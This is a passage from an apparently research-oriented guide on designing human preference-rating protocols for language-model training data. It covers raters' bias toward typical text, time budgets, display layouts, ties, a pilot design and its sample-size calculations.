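
- The first group reads and decides without a limit.
- The second reads without a limit but has ten seconds to decide once the replies disappear.
- The third has a limit on the whole task.

If only the third group favours typical text more strongly, the likely cause is that raters did not read all of the text, and shortening the replies might help as much as allowing more time. If the second group does too, hasty judgment is part of the problem.

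A cheaper test uses a method from research on reasoning, in which people give the first answer that comes to mind and then take as long as they like over a final one. Raters could mark a first choice as soon as they finish reading and confirm or change it later. If most of the changes are from stock replies to fresher ones, extra time reduces the preference for typical text. But some raters will keep their first choice to be consistent, so the method probably understates the effect of time.

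### A time budget for two 400-word replies

A sensible time limit is based first on the number of words to be read. In the mouse-tracking study, the raters who agreed with each other read about 190 words a minute (315 milliseconds per word). Some participants complained that uncovering text with a mouse slowed them down, so ordinary reading should be faster. The table uses 190 words a minute as a slow pace and assumes 240 for a typical rater and 300 for a fast one.

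It also assumes a 50-word prompt, 200 words of re-reading and 15 seconds to decide. Raters re-read something in about half of trials, so a limit that left no time for re-reading would interrupt a common habit.

| Step | 190 words a minute | 240 words a minute | 300 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt | 16 s | 13 s | 10 s |
| Read both replies | 252 s | 200 s | 160 s |
| Re-read 200 words | 63 s | 50 s | 40 s |
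| Decide | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Total | 5 min 46 s | 4 min 38 s | 3 min 45 s |

At the pace set by Blair and Mumford's deadline, a typical rater would read 68 words in 17 seconds, enough for the prompt and one or two sentences of the first reply. Even 90 seconds would cover only the prompt and about three quarters of one reply, so under either limit raters would mostly be judging how the replies open.

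The time allowed should depend on the length of each pair. Two coffee jokes and their prompt total about 40 words, which take 10 seconds to read at the typical pace. Adding 15 seconds to decide gives a limit of 25 seconds. A single two-minute limit would be more than enough for the jokes but far too short for the essays, so it could raise the typicality weight on long replies only. Raters need more time per word for difficult material, and they also need more time for extra tasks such as scoring originality separately or writing a sentence about what is new in each reply.

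### Minimums, maximums, delays and pay

The budget of 4 minutes 38 seconds is an estimate of how long careful work takes. Using it as a strict limit is probably the least useful option. If times varied evenly around the budget, half the raters who read at the typical pace would need longer, and a countdown would make them watch the clock. A generous limit of about ten minutes is still useful for releasing pairs that a rater has abandoned, but raters don't need to see it.

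A minimum time catches raters who click without reading, but it has to allow for very fast readers. The professional reader in the story study covered two stories and answered six questions in a median of 108 seconds, a pace of nearly 600 words a minute. At that speed, the prompt and two 400-word replies would take about 85 seconds. The designer could therefore set the minimum at 60 seconds and flag faster judgments for review instead of rejecting them. Some will be legitimate, since a rater can reject a reply in the wrong language almost immediately, but a rater who makes nearly every choice in 20 seconds is probably not reading the replies in full.

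It is better not to tell raters about the time threshold. Raters who know it can leave the page open that long without reading, and their recorded times will look normal.

A forced delay hides the answer buttons until a set time has passed. It prevents an instant click, but it annoys raters who have finished and doesn't give anyone a reason to think. If Graf and Landwehr are right, a short task would work better than an empty wait. For jokes, the rater could write a few words explaining each one. For long replies, de Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions about the later parts, which would encourage raters to read to the end. The questions should be about content, not merit, so that they don't lead raters towards one reply. Since each question adds work, a designer with a limited budget could ask one on a random fifth of the pairs.

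A flat fee can create time pressure even without a time limit. The readers in the story study had no deadline for each pair, but each received $100 for 60 pairs, or $1.67 a pair, so taking longer lowered their hourly rate. At their median speeds, the fastest reader earned about $56 an hour and the slowest about $14, not counting training.

If a project has to pay per item, it should at least set the price by length. At $20 an hour, the time budgeted for two 400-word replies is worth about $1.54, and the time for two coffee jokes about 14 cents. With one flat price, raters would have the strongest reason to hurry on the longest texts, where hurrying leaves the most unread. Pricing by length still leaves some incentive to hurry, because a rater who finishes the long pair in 90 seconds earns the equivalent of $62 an hour.

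Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, though it creates a smaller incentive to dawdle. Dawdling costs money but damages the labels less than rushing does, and the designer can detect it by looking for raters who are consistently slow on pairs that others find easy. Hourly pay is the safer choice for open-ended prompts, where a good reply may take a moment to appreciate, but it works only if no quota brings back the pressure to rush. A target of 20 long pairs an hour, for example, allows three minutes for each, less than even the brisk reader in the table needs.

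## Showing replies side by side or one at a time

The time budget for two 400-word replies was based on a side-by-side display. When raters see one reply at a time, the designer works out the preferences afterwards by comparing the replies' scores.

Either layout could strengthen the preference for typical text. Seeing the two coffee jokes together may make it more obvious that the mugging joke is easier to take in, or that the gap-year joke is fresher. No published study seems to have varied the layout and measured how strongly raters favour familiar or likely text. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with drawings, dictionaries and job candidates, and from studies of how often scores and direct choices agree.

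### Ease of reading stands out by contrast

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people take little notice of how easy something is to process unless it is easier or harder than what came before, or than they expected. In one experiment they describe, people judged whether statements were true. Statements seemed truer in high-contrast print than in faint print, but only when the print differed from that of the statements just before.

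Repetition works in a similar way. In *Mix me a list*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) studied the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more after seeing them before, and a related effect in which repeated statements seem more believable. Both effects were strong when people rated a mixture of repeated and new items, and disappeared when every item was repeated. Wänke and Hansen also cite a pooled analysis of 51 studies, which suggests that new statements seem less believable when they appear among repeated ones. If the same is true of jokes, the gap-year joke would seem worse beside the mugging joke than alone.

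Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, tested the same idea with simple drawings of everyday objects, each shown for less than half a second. In the first experiment, 32 people saw clear drawings and another 32 saw drawings covered in visual noise. The first group found the drawings easier to see but didn't like them any more than the second group did (about 3.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9). In the second experiment, 33 people saw both kinds and liked the clear drawings more.

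Showing replies one at a time may not remove the contrast between easy and hard ones. In the second experiment, the drawings appeared one at a time, and seeing both kinds in the same session was enough to produce the preference. A rater who scores fifty replies in a row also reads easy ones after hard ones. The contrast may have more influence in a side-by-side display, where it is immediate, but none of these experiments tested that.

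### Originality may need something to compare with

The argument for showing replies together comes from Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). Hsee asked students what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, though this difference was not statistically significant. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one.

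Hsee's explanation is that anyone can tell a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. Comparing options side by side therefore shifts weight from qualities that are easy to judge alone to those that are hard to judge alone.

In a second study, reported in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), students set salaries for two programmers. One had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in the language the job required, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 if it was the one with excellent grades and $26,800 if it was the experienced one. Students who saw both offered an average of $31,200 to the one with excellent grades and $33,200 to the experienced one.

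In the coffee pair, ease of reading may be like the torn cover and originality like the number of entries. A rater who sees only the gap-year joke notices at once that it takes some working out, but may not notice how unusual it is. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the one with 31 intact pieces. A rater who sees a long reply on its own may likewise mark it down for one clumsy paragraph, even if the rest contains everything in a smoother reply and more.

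The argument depends on originality being hard to judge in a reply shown alone, and the evidence on that is mixed. Licuanan and colleagues studied people's tendency to underrate highly original ideas. But a study of 49 creative professionals and 65 account executives in advertising, summarised in the Advertising Research Foundation's *The Effect of Creative Ideation Processes on External Judges’ Assessments*, found originality "relatively easy to recognize and accept". Rietzschel's students also judged originality well, but they had 50 ideas to compare. An experienced rater who has read hundreds of chatbot jokes can compare a new one with those they remember, and so may need a second reply less than a newcomer does.

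A designer could also give raters a comparison without showing a second reply. Hsee and colleagues reason that people who know only the average value of a quality can sort things into good and bad, and that people who know the best and worst values can make finer distinctions. A single-reply screen could therefore include a note such as "Eight out of ten chatbots answered this prompt with the same joke." Raters would learn how common the joke is without a second text making the first feel easier or harder to read. However, many raters would take the note as a hint to value originality, so a study using it would test an instruction as well as a layout.

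Both theories could be right. The earlier formula for the measured typicality weight is α − ω × s, and a side-by-side display may raise both α and ω, the credit for originality. With s at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the measured weight would fall only if ω rose by more than twice as much as α.

### Scores and choices for the same replies

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two formats on short replies from an early open model, Alpaca-7B. Thirteen crowdworkers scored replies one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between pairs of the same replies or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They then used the scores to work out which reply in each pair was preferred, and compared the results with the direct choices.

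The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for humans, but its tables show that this was the figure for GPT-3.5, which did the same task.) Most of the disagreement involved a tie in one format:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

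Suppose a rater finds the gap-year joke slightly better. The rater might give both jokes a 6 on a seven-point scale, but pick the gap-year joke when asked to choose between them. Bansal and colleagues would count this as a disagreement, although the rater has been consistent. Such ties were likely because about 80% of replies scored above 4, so most received a 5, 6 or 7.

Ordinary disagreement between raters could account for much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues measured how well a fourth rater's choices matched the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side had called a tie, and got 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between the two formats is 63.1%. Each format's result combines three people's answers, which should make it more reliable than a single rater's. The layout may therefore still have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the headline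 figure suggests.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided part of this problem by having the same people use both formats. Thirty-three computer science students scored replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same replies in pairs. The two formats gave the same result 60% of the time and opposite winners 12% of the time, close to the 14% in the earlier study.

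Neither format made the students agree more with one another. Two students' results matched for 59% of pairs when they chose directly and for 54% when the researchers compared their scores, but direct choices also produced opposite winners more often (19% against 14%). Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so it is unclear how much of the 12% comes from the format and how much from people changing their minds.

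Bansal and colleagues think that raters weigh different qualities in each format, but their evidence is a few examples that raters explained, and these are inconsistent. The paper's abstract reports that raters gave higher scores to denser replies but cared more about accuracy when choosing between replies. In an example from the main text, raters preferred a reply for its density when choosing, but marked it down for its density when scoring it alone. Pairs on which the formats disagreed tended to be closer in quality, and typicality is most likely to decide the outcome in such pairs.

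The format also affected which model seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its direct choices between replies, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared these picks with replies from an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the replies instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, a gap too small on 553 prompts to favor either model. A lead of about six points in one format disappeared in the other, so a designer should not judge a new layout only by evaluations that use the same layout.

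### Comparison can magnify irrelevant differences

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style influences four open language models more when they compare two replies than when they score each one separately. The researchers recorded which reply each model preferred, rewrote the other to be more assertive, more flattering or more elaborate without changing its content, and asked again. This reversed about 35% of direct choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

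In another test, the judges assessed only how well replies followed their formatting instructions, and all the replies did so equally well. Judges who scored each reply separately gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs, but in direct comparisons they declared a tie for only 2% to 7%. The separate scores were fine enough to show real differences, since replies that followed the instructions still scored higher than replies that broke them. When the researchers made the worse reply more assertive, the scores remained accurate, but direct choices became much less accurate.

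If human raters behave like the model judges and are drawn to a familiar style, a side-by-side display would raise the typicality weight. But the elaborate rewrites used dense, academic language, which is usually harder to read, and they reversed direct choices about as often as the assertive ones. Comparison seems to have magnified whatever difference stood out, which for a coffee joke could be its smoothness or its freshness. Nik Khah and Bahreini's results also suggest that a model judge is a poor guide to human taste for typical text.

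### Why more agreement can mean more bias

Two studies from 2026 found clearer advantages for comparisons than Dsouza and Kovatchev did. In the first, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when based on scores (0.697).

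The setup favored comparisons because, for each quality, each expert judged a painting in about 24 pairs but scored it only once, and because a five-point scale can't give 50 paintings different scores. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage over scores even with equal numbers of judgments. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, which makes the result relevant to jokes and stories.

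In the second study, *JudgmentBench*, 51 practising lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks they compared two documents, and for others they scored each document against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria worth points. The document meant to be better won 66.9% of direct comparisons, but it scored higher on the rubric only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric took 4.7 minutes.

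A rubric is very different from one overall score, so this result isn't about layout alone. The better documents were also longer, which seems to have helped the lawyers identify them. The researchers link this extra length to about 66% of the margin by which direct comparisons beat chance. If that share is right, the lawyers would have picked the better document only about 56% of the time without length as a cue. Length may be a fair sign of thoroughness in legal work, but the researchers suggest that comparisons may have been quick partly because the lawyers relied on such cues.

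When lawyers compared documents for the same task, 66.2% of their judgments matched the majority of their colleagues. Figures like this are tempting evidence that a layout works, but raters can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose the two coffee jokes are equally good, and raters choose independently. The chance that two of them agree then depends only on how many prefer the mugging joke:

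| Raters who choose the mugging joke | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 54% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |

If a new layout moved raters from the second row to the fourth, agreement would rise from 54% to 82%, but only because raters would prefer the stock joke more strongly. A designer who looked only at agreement would adopt that layout. Removing the preference would lower agreement to 50%, which would make the labels look worse to the same designer.

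Rater agreement is more useful when calculated separately for two kinds of planted pair. High agreement is a good sign when one reply is clearly better. For pairs that an independent panel has judged equal, agreement well above 50% means that raters share a preference for something the panel did not count as quality, and the designer can check whether it is typicality.

### Comparing the two layouts fairly

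Direct choices and separate scores differ in both the layout and the kind of answer raters give. Bansal and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of layout in an extra test, where raters saw two replies together but scored each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different result from scores given to replies shown one at a time. Only the display had changed, but the 58% again includes ties, and the paper doesn't report how many, so it isn't clear evidence that layout has a large effect.

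Using the same scale in both layouts is still a good idea when measuring the typicality weight. A regression that predicts winners has to leave out ties, which are usually more common when replies are shown one at a time (41% of pairs in the main study by Bansal and colleagues, against 31% in direct choices). The estimates for the two layouts would then come from different sets of pairs. If raters score replies in both layouts, the designer can keep every pair by predicting the difference in scores from the difference in log-likelihood.

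Replies shown one at a time can go to different raters or to the same rater. Hsee and colleagues point out that judgments are fully separate only if different people see the two options, because someone who sees both in turn may remember the first and compare. Giving the two coffee jokes to different raters prevents this, but some raters score more generously than others, which adds noise. Giving both jokes to one rater, with other prompts in between, avoids that noise but allows some comparison. Using different raters is therefore better for testing whether comparison affects scores, but a designer who wants cheap, consistent labels will probably prefer to give both replies to the same rater.

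Showing replies one at a time probably won't eliminate the preference for typical text by itself, since the HelpSteer estimate of the typicality weight came from replies scored this way. But raters who score replies separately may still have seen several replies to the same prompt.

### Two replies or more

Showing more than two replies at once reduces the reading needed for each preference pair. A rater who ranks four replies produces six pairs. If each reply has 400 words, a typical rater reads the prompt and all four replies in about 7 minutes, while reading six separate pairs would take about 21. But the six labels are not independent. If three of the replies tell the mugging joke and the rater ranks the gap-year joke last, that one judgment produces three labels against the gap-year joke.

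Adding a third option can also change how people judge the first two. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports two studies in which a third option changed the difference between joint and separate judgments. Tripathi and colleagues found a similar effect when two models ranked three replies. Replacing one reply reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced reply came last in the list, and in 14% to 17% when it came first.

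Nobody seems to have tested how the number of replies on screen affects the preference for typical text, and the two theories again predict different effects. In a list of three mugging jokes and one gap-year joke, the original one is easy to spot. But each retelling makes the mugging joke easier to process, at least until the rater tires of it. For long texts, showing two replies is safer, because raters will probably skip more of each essay if they have four to read. For jokes, showing four is worth testing if the designer removes near-duplicates first.

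### Position and order

Designers can easily deal with position effects by randomly choosing which reply goes on the left. A habit of picking the left-hand reply then adds noise without favouring typical text, but it makes raters' preferences look weaker than they are. If raters pick the mugging joke 64% of the time when they judge properly, but just take the left-hand reply in a fifth of cases, the observed rate falls to about 61%.

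Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, with no preference in the rest. This doesn't prove that they favored a reply for being first. They also gave the first replies higher scores when they saw them alone, so those replies were probably better. Position is a bigger problem with some model judges. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their study partly because position affected them so strongly.

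Order needs more care when replies appear one at a time, because raters can judge each reply against the one before it. If the research on relative fluency applies to text, the gap-year joke will seem harder to process after five stock jokes than after five unusual ones. The designer should shuffle replies separately for each rater and record the order. The regression can then include how typical the previous reply was, which would also directly test whether contrast matters for text.

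### Whether to allow ties

Raters who have to choose between two replies of about equal quality may pick the more typical one. When they are allowed not to choose, they often don't. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the combined answers were ties for 31% of pairs, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had no preference in 20% of their judgments. *JudgmentBench* did not allow ties in comparisons.

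How the designer handles the ties afterwards is just as important. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training, because their way of fitting a reward model requires a winner in each pair. In the earlier example, a typicality weight of 0.57 leads 64% of raters to choose the mugging joke. If 30% of all raters call it a tie instead, and the rest split in the same proportion, dropping the ties leaves the weight at 0.57. Counting each tie as half a win for each joke lowers the mugging joke's share to 60% and the weight to about 0.40.

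Zhao and colleagues used a third method, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that treats ties as a separate outcome. Like half-wins, it keeps the information that raters saw little difference between the two replies. A reward model needs that information to learn that two jokes are equally good.

The calculation assumes that raters who would have chosen the gap-year joke are as likely to switch to a tie as those who would have chosen the mugging joke. If people who slightly prefer the gap-year joke are less sure, they will use the tie option more often, and the remaining labels will favour the mugging joke more strongly than before. Tired raters may also press "equal" to avoid thinking. The designer can check for this with planted pairs in which one reply is clearly better, since careful raters should almost never call those a tie.

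### Asking for a reason before the choice

Requiring raters to give a reason is the least studied of these choices. Bansal and colleagues included a box for explanations when they wanted to understand particular disagreements, but removed it for the main collection, so they have no comparison of labels with and without it. Tripathi and colleagues leave the effect of explanations on model judges to future work.

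Having to give a reason makes the rater stop and think, which could give the gap-year joke the extra moment it needs. But raters may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. They can easily write that the mugging joke is clear and has a proper punchline, but it is harder to explain why a year of drifting is a funny way to describe cold brew. *JudgmentBench* suggests a similar reason for the weak results of its rubrics, which is that experienced lawyers may recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find hard to list. The paper adds that the particular rubrics it used may also be to blame.

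The wording of the request probably also matters. "Why is this reply better?" asks raters to justify a decision they may already have made, while "What does each reply do that the other doesn't?" makes them look at both replies before deciding.

Asking raters for a reason after they choose seems safer, because it can't change a choice they have already made. It can still affect later choices, since raters who expect to give a reason may start choosing replies they can easily justify. A designer who wants reasons only to learn what raters respond to can collect them from a small separate group and keep that group's labels out of the training data.

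## Putting the choices together and testing them before full collection

A developer who wants preference pairs for short stories has to choose the question raters answer, the time limit and the screen layout together. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from other tasks, so it makes sense to write a provisional protocol and test its least certain parts in a pilot before paying for the full collection. The protocol below is for prompts such as "Write a short story about a bear", with replies of about 400 words.

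### A protocol for short stories

1. Separate prompts with many good answers from prompts with one. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 35,000 real user prompts this way, and three quarters had many good answers. Raters should judge the story prompts in their own batches, with their own guidelines.
2. Collect stories with different ideas. Using several models doesn't guarantee this. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write 50 metaphors about time each, most of the answers fell into two groups, one about a river and the other about a weaver. The developer should sample many stories from its own model, add some by other models and human writers, and keep only one or two with the same idea.
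3. Have a first group of raters remove stories that ignore the prompt or contradict themselves. They should keep strange stories that make sense.
4. Put the question on every screen: "How good is this story as an answer to the prompt? Give credit for an idea you would be unlikely to get from another chatbot. Unusual wording alone does not count."
5. Show two stories of similar length side by side, with a random choice of which goes on the left. Raters score each from 1 to 7, then choose the better one or call a tie. They don't give reasons.
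6. Pay by the hour, budget 4 minutes 38 seconds per pair and show no countdown. The system releases a pair after ten minutes and flags answers given in under a minute.
7. Limit sessions to about an hour, or 13 pairs. Include some pairs with a clearly better story, and repeat a few pairs with the sides swapped.
8. Run the pilot, settle the design and start the full collection. Keep including some pairs of equal quality, so that a later rise in the typicality weight doesn't go unnoticed.

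The originality instruction that applies only to ties would be milder than the one in step 4. But it makes sense only when raters see two stories at once, and the pilot also has to show stories one at a time.

A factual question, such as how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, needs a different protocol. The main task is to check the facts, and someone with access to reliable sources should do this for each reply separately before anyone compares replies. The rating question should not reward originality, and the time limit should allow for looking things up.

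Raters also need a way to reject both replies. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, people picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they judged that both replies contained made-up information. Pairs of replies to factual questions are a poor test of the preference for typical text, because being true often makes an answer more likely as text.

### The pilot

The pilot tests two versions of each of three choices, which makes eight combinations, or arms.

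| Choice | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Only the first sentence of the question | All three sentences |
| Time | 3 minutes 30 seconds per pair | No visible limit |
| Display | Side by side | One story at a time |

The short limit gives a typical rater time to read the prompt and both stories once, with almost no time to re-read or reflect. When time runs out, the screen displays a request for an immediate answer, so slow readers stay in the data. In the single-reply arms, the same rater scores both stories, with stories for other prompts in between, and has half the time for each story.

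A computer should assign individual raters to arms at random within each supplier and work shift. If one supplier staffed all the originality arms, a difference between suppliers would look like an effect of the wording. Each rater should stay in one arm, because someone who has read the originality instruction would still remember it in another arm.

Every arm uses the same pairs of stories. The two stories in each pair are about the same length, and an independent panel judges them equal in quality. They also come from the same source, so that a preference for human writing isn't mistaken for a preference for unusual text. A base model from another family supplies the log-likelihoods. The designer estimates the main outcome, the typicality weight, by adding an interaction term for each of the three changes to the earlier regression.

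The designer also has to check whether the labels get worse. Each rater judges 26 pairs over two sessions: 20 of equal quality, four with a clearly better story and two repeats. Raters should still choose the better story in the four clear pairs at a high rate, and agreement on those pairs should stay high. A fall towards 50% agreement on the equal pairs doesn't mean the labels have got worse. In the full collection, where quality varies, the panel can also score a sample of the winning stories.

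Before the pilot, the designer should decide what results would justify a change. For example, the typicality weight might have to fall by at least a third, with a loss of no more than three percentage points on the clear pairs.

### Turning scores into choices

Raters in the single-reply arms give scores, and raters in the side-by-side arms also make direct choices. A regression on scores estimates how many points a story gains for each extra nat of log-likelihood per token, while a regression on choices estimates a change in log odds. Because these units differ, the designer must convert the scores to choices before comparing the estimates. For each rater and pair, the story with the higher score counts as the rater's choice, and equal scores count as a tie.

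Ties can make the displays appear to affect the preference for typical text differently when they don't. Suppose one story in each pair is more typical by one nat, and raters would choose it 64% of the time under either display if ties weren't allowed. Suppose they tie on 31% of pairs shown side by side and 41% of pairs shown one story at a time, the rates in the study by Bansal and colleagues. If each tie counts as half a win for each story, the measured typicality weight is 0.39 side by side and 0.33 one at a time. To avoid this, the designer can convert scores to choices in all eight arms and keep the direct choices for a second analysis.

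Scores also miss some preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct comparisons to the five-point scores in HelpSteer2. Preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in scores, but raters still consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. A seven-point scale should capture some of these preferences, but probably not all.

If different people score the two stories, the designer has to adjust for each person's habits. Raj, in *PEBS*, notes that raters differ in how generous they are and how much of the scale they use. A 5 from someone who averages 4 is a better mark than a 6 from someone who averages 6, so comparing the raw scores could pick the wrong winner. Raj estimates a correction for each rater and pulls it towards the average for all raters, which is useful when each person has scored only a few dozen stories. On one public dataset,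 this reduced prediction error by 8.6% compared with a standard method.

### How many comparisons the pilot needs

Suppose the likelier story leads by 0.5 nats per token. With a typicality weight of 0.57, raters choose it with probability

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.57 × 0.5)) = 0.571

With half that weight, the probability is p₂ = 0.536. The number of comparisons needed in each arm to tell these apart is

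n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Without rounding, n is about 3,100. n is large because halving the preference changes only about one choice in 28.

The number of comparisons needed, n, is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap in log-likelihood. But the formula assumes independent comparisons, and one rater's choices tend to resemble each other. A standard correction multiplies n by the Kish design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's choices. The last column assumes 20 pairs per rater and an invented ρ of 0.05, which together almost double n.

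| Gap (nats per token) | Likelier story wins, α = 0.57 | Likelier story wins, α = 0.285 | Comparisons per arm | With 20 pairs per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 54% | 3,100 | 6,100 |
| 1.0 | 64% | 57% | 810 | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 61% | 380 | 740 |
| 2.0 | 76% | 64% | 230 | 450 |

At $20 an hour and the full time budget, eight arms would cost about $98,000 with gaps of 0.5 and $25,000 with gaps of 1.0. Ties raise the cost because they give little information about which story raters favour. If 41% of pairs end in a tie, raters need to compare about 5,300 pairs to produce 3,100 winners.

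Finding pairs with large gaps takes more work. Zhang and colleagues' HelpSteer results imply that the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.62, so a gap of 0.5 is common. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about one pair in ten would reach 1.0 and one in seventy would reach 1.5. Stories may vary more than HelpSteer's replies, but Nik Khah and Bahreini found that large gaps also make it harder to match quality. Gaps of about 1.0 are a reasonable compromise, provided the panel rejects any pair it doesn't judge equal.

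A smaller pilot could combine arms, comparing the four with the originality wording against the four without it, and likewise for time and display. With gaps of 1.0, it would need about 160 raters and $6,400. It could detect a halving from any one change, but probably not whether, say, a short time limit cancels the benefit of the originality wording. The full pilot has about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the halving.

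The typicality weight could also be smaller for stories. Distinguishing a weight of 0.30 from one of 0.15 with typicality gaps of 0.5 would take about 11,200 independent comparisons per arm. A first batch of a few hundred judgments would give rough estimates of the typicality weight and ρ, so the designer could revise the numbers before committing the rest of the budget.

### Signs that the design is failing

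A lower typicality weight can hide several problems, each with its own signs.

| Failure | Signs | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Careless text wins | Raters choose the worse story when it is the stranger one | Tone down the originality wording |
| Raters split into two camps | The average is near 50%, but individual raters are far above or below it | Ask both camps how they understood the question |
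| The effect fades over a session | Raters choose likely stories more often in later pairs | Shorten sessions |
| Choices follow position | Raters reverse their choice when the sides swap | Check attention and the screen layout |

To detect the first problem, researchers should give each rater four clear pairs, two in which the better story is the likelier one and two in which it is the less likely one. Raters who reward oddness will mostly fail the first kind, while raters who click at random will fail both kinds. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness as flipping a coin on some pairs and judging the rest properly. A rater who would otherwise get 95% of the clear pairs right gets 86% if they flip a coin on a fifth of them.

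Liu and colleagues recommend checking raters against their own repeated answers, because an expert who disagrees with a rater may have different taste. Under the coin-flip model, a rater who is careless on a fifth of pairs repeats their choice about 82% of the time. Two repeats are too few to judge one rater, but the combined repeats from all raters in an arm show whether that arm makes raters less consistent.

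Raters often divided widely in the data from Jiang and colleagues. An even split can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps want opposite things, and combined results make the two cases hard to tell apart. Suppose half the raters choose the likelier story 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The overall share is 50%, and two randomly chosen raters agree half the time, as they would if everyone had flipped coins. The camps appear only in each rater's own average. To check that they are real, the designer can split each rater's pairs in two and see whether the same people choose the likelier story unusually often or rarely in both halves.

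Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, show that labels can get worse during a project even when overall agreement looks fine. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement was 0.76 overall, but fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. They worked faster as the project went on, but speed didn't predict agreement. The sharpest drop came in a batch that overlapped with university deadlines.

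Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat this time gap as the main predictor of agreement. But the students could also have agreed more on tweets they labelled within the same minute because they sat together and talked, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

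In a story pilot that randomizes which side each story appears on, a rater who judges each pair on its merits should choose the same side about twice in a row on average, so much longer runs suggest inattention. The designer can test whether the effect of the wording fades by checking whether the typicality weight rises with the number of pairs a rater has already judged.

A change in a rater's labeling between days can look like fading. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether phrases in research papers were annoying. One used the "annoying" label more often in a second batch, done on a different day, but at a steady rate within each batch. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. Because the items came in random order, the drift affected the overall rate more than it affected comparisons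 between groups of papers. For the same reason, the arms of a pilot should run at the same time, with the pairs in random order.

The position of a reply on the screen usually has a small effect on people's choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters chose the second reply 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, but stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Randomising which reply comes second removes that doubt. In *PARIKSHA*, researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the replies swapped, and people gave the same answer more than 90% of the time.

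Raters' explanations are a poor way to detect any of these failures. In a study reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and justified each choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the reply they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet.

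### When raters' circumstances change their judgments

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress can change what raters prefer. They call this a rater state shift and suspect that strained raters favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. There is no direct evidence for this hypothesis from preference rating so far. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mostly from people who moderate harmful content.

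The proposal doesn't mention typical text. A tired or distressed rater might also favour whatever is easiest to read, but that is a further guess. A story project could test both ideas, since some of its prompts will ask for stories about violence or grief.

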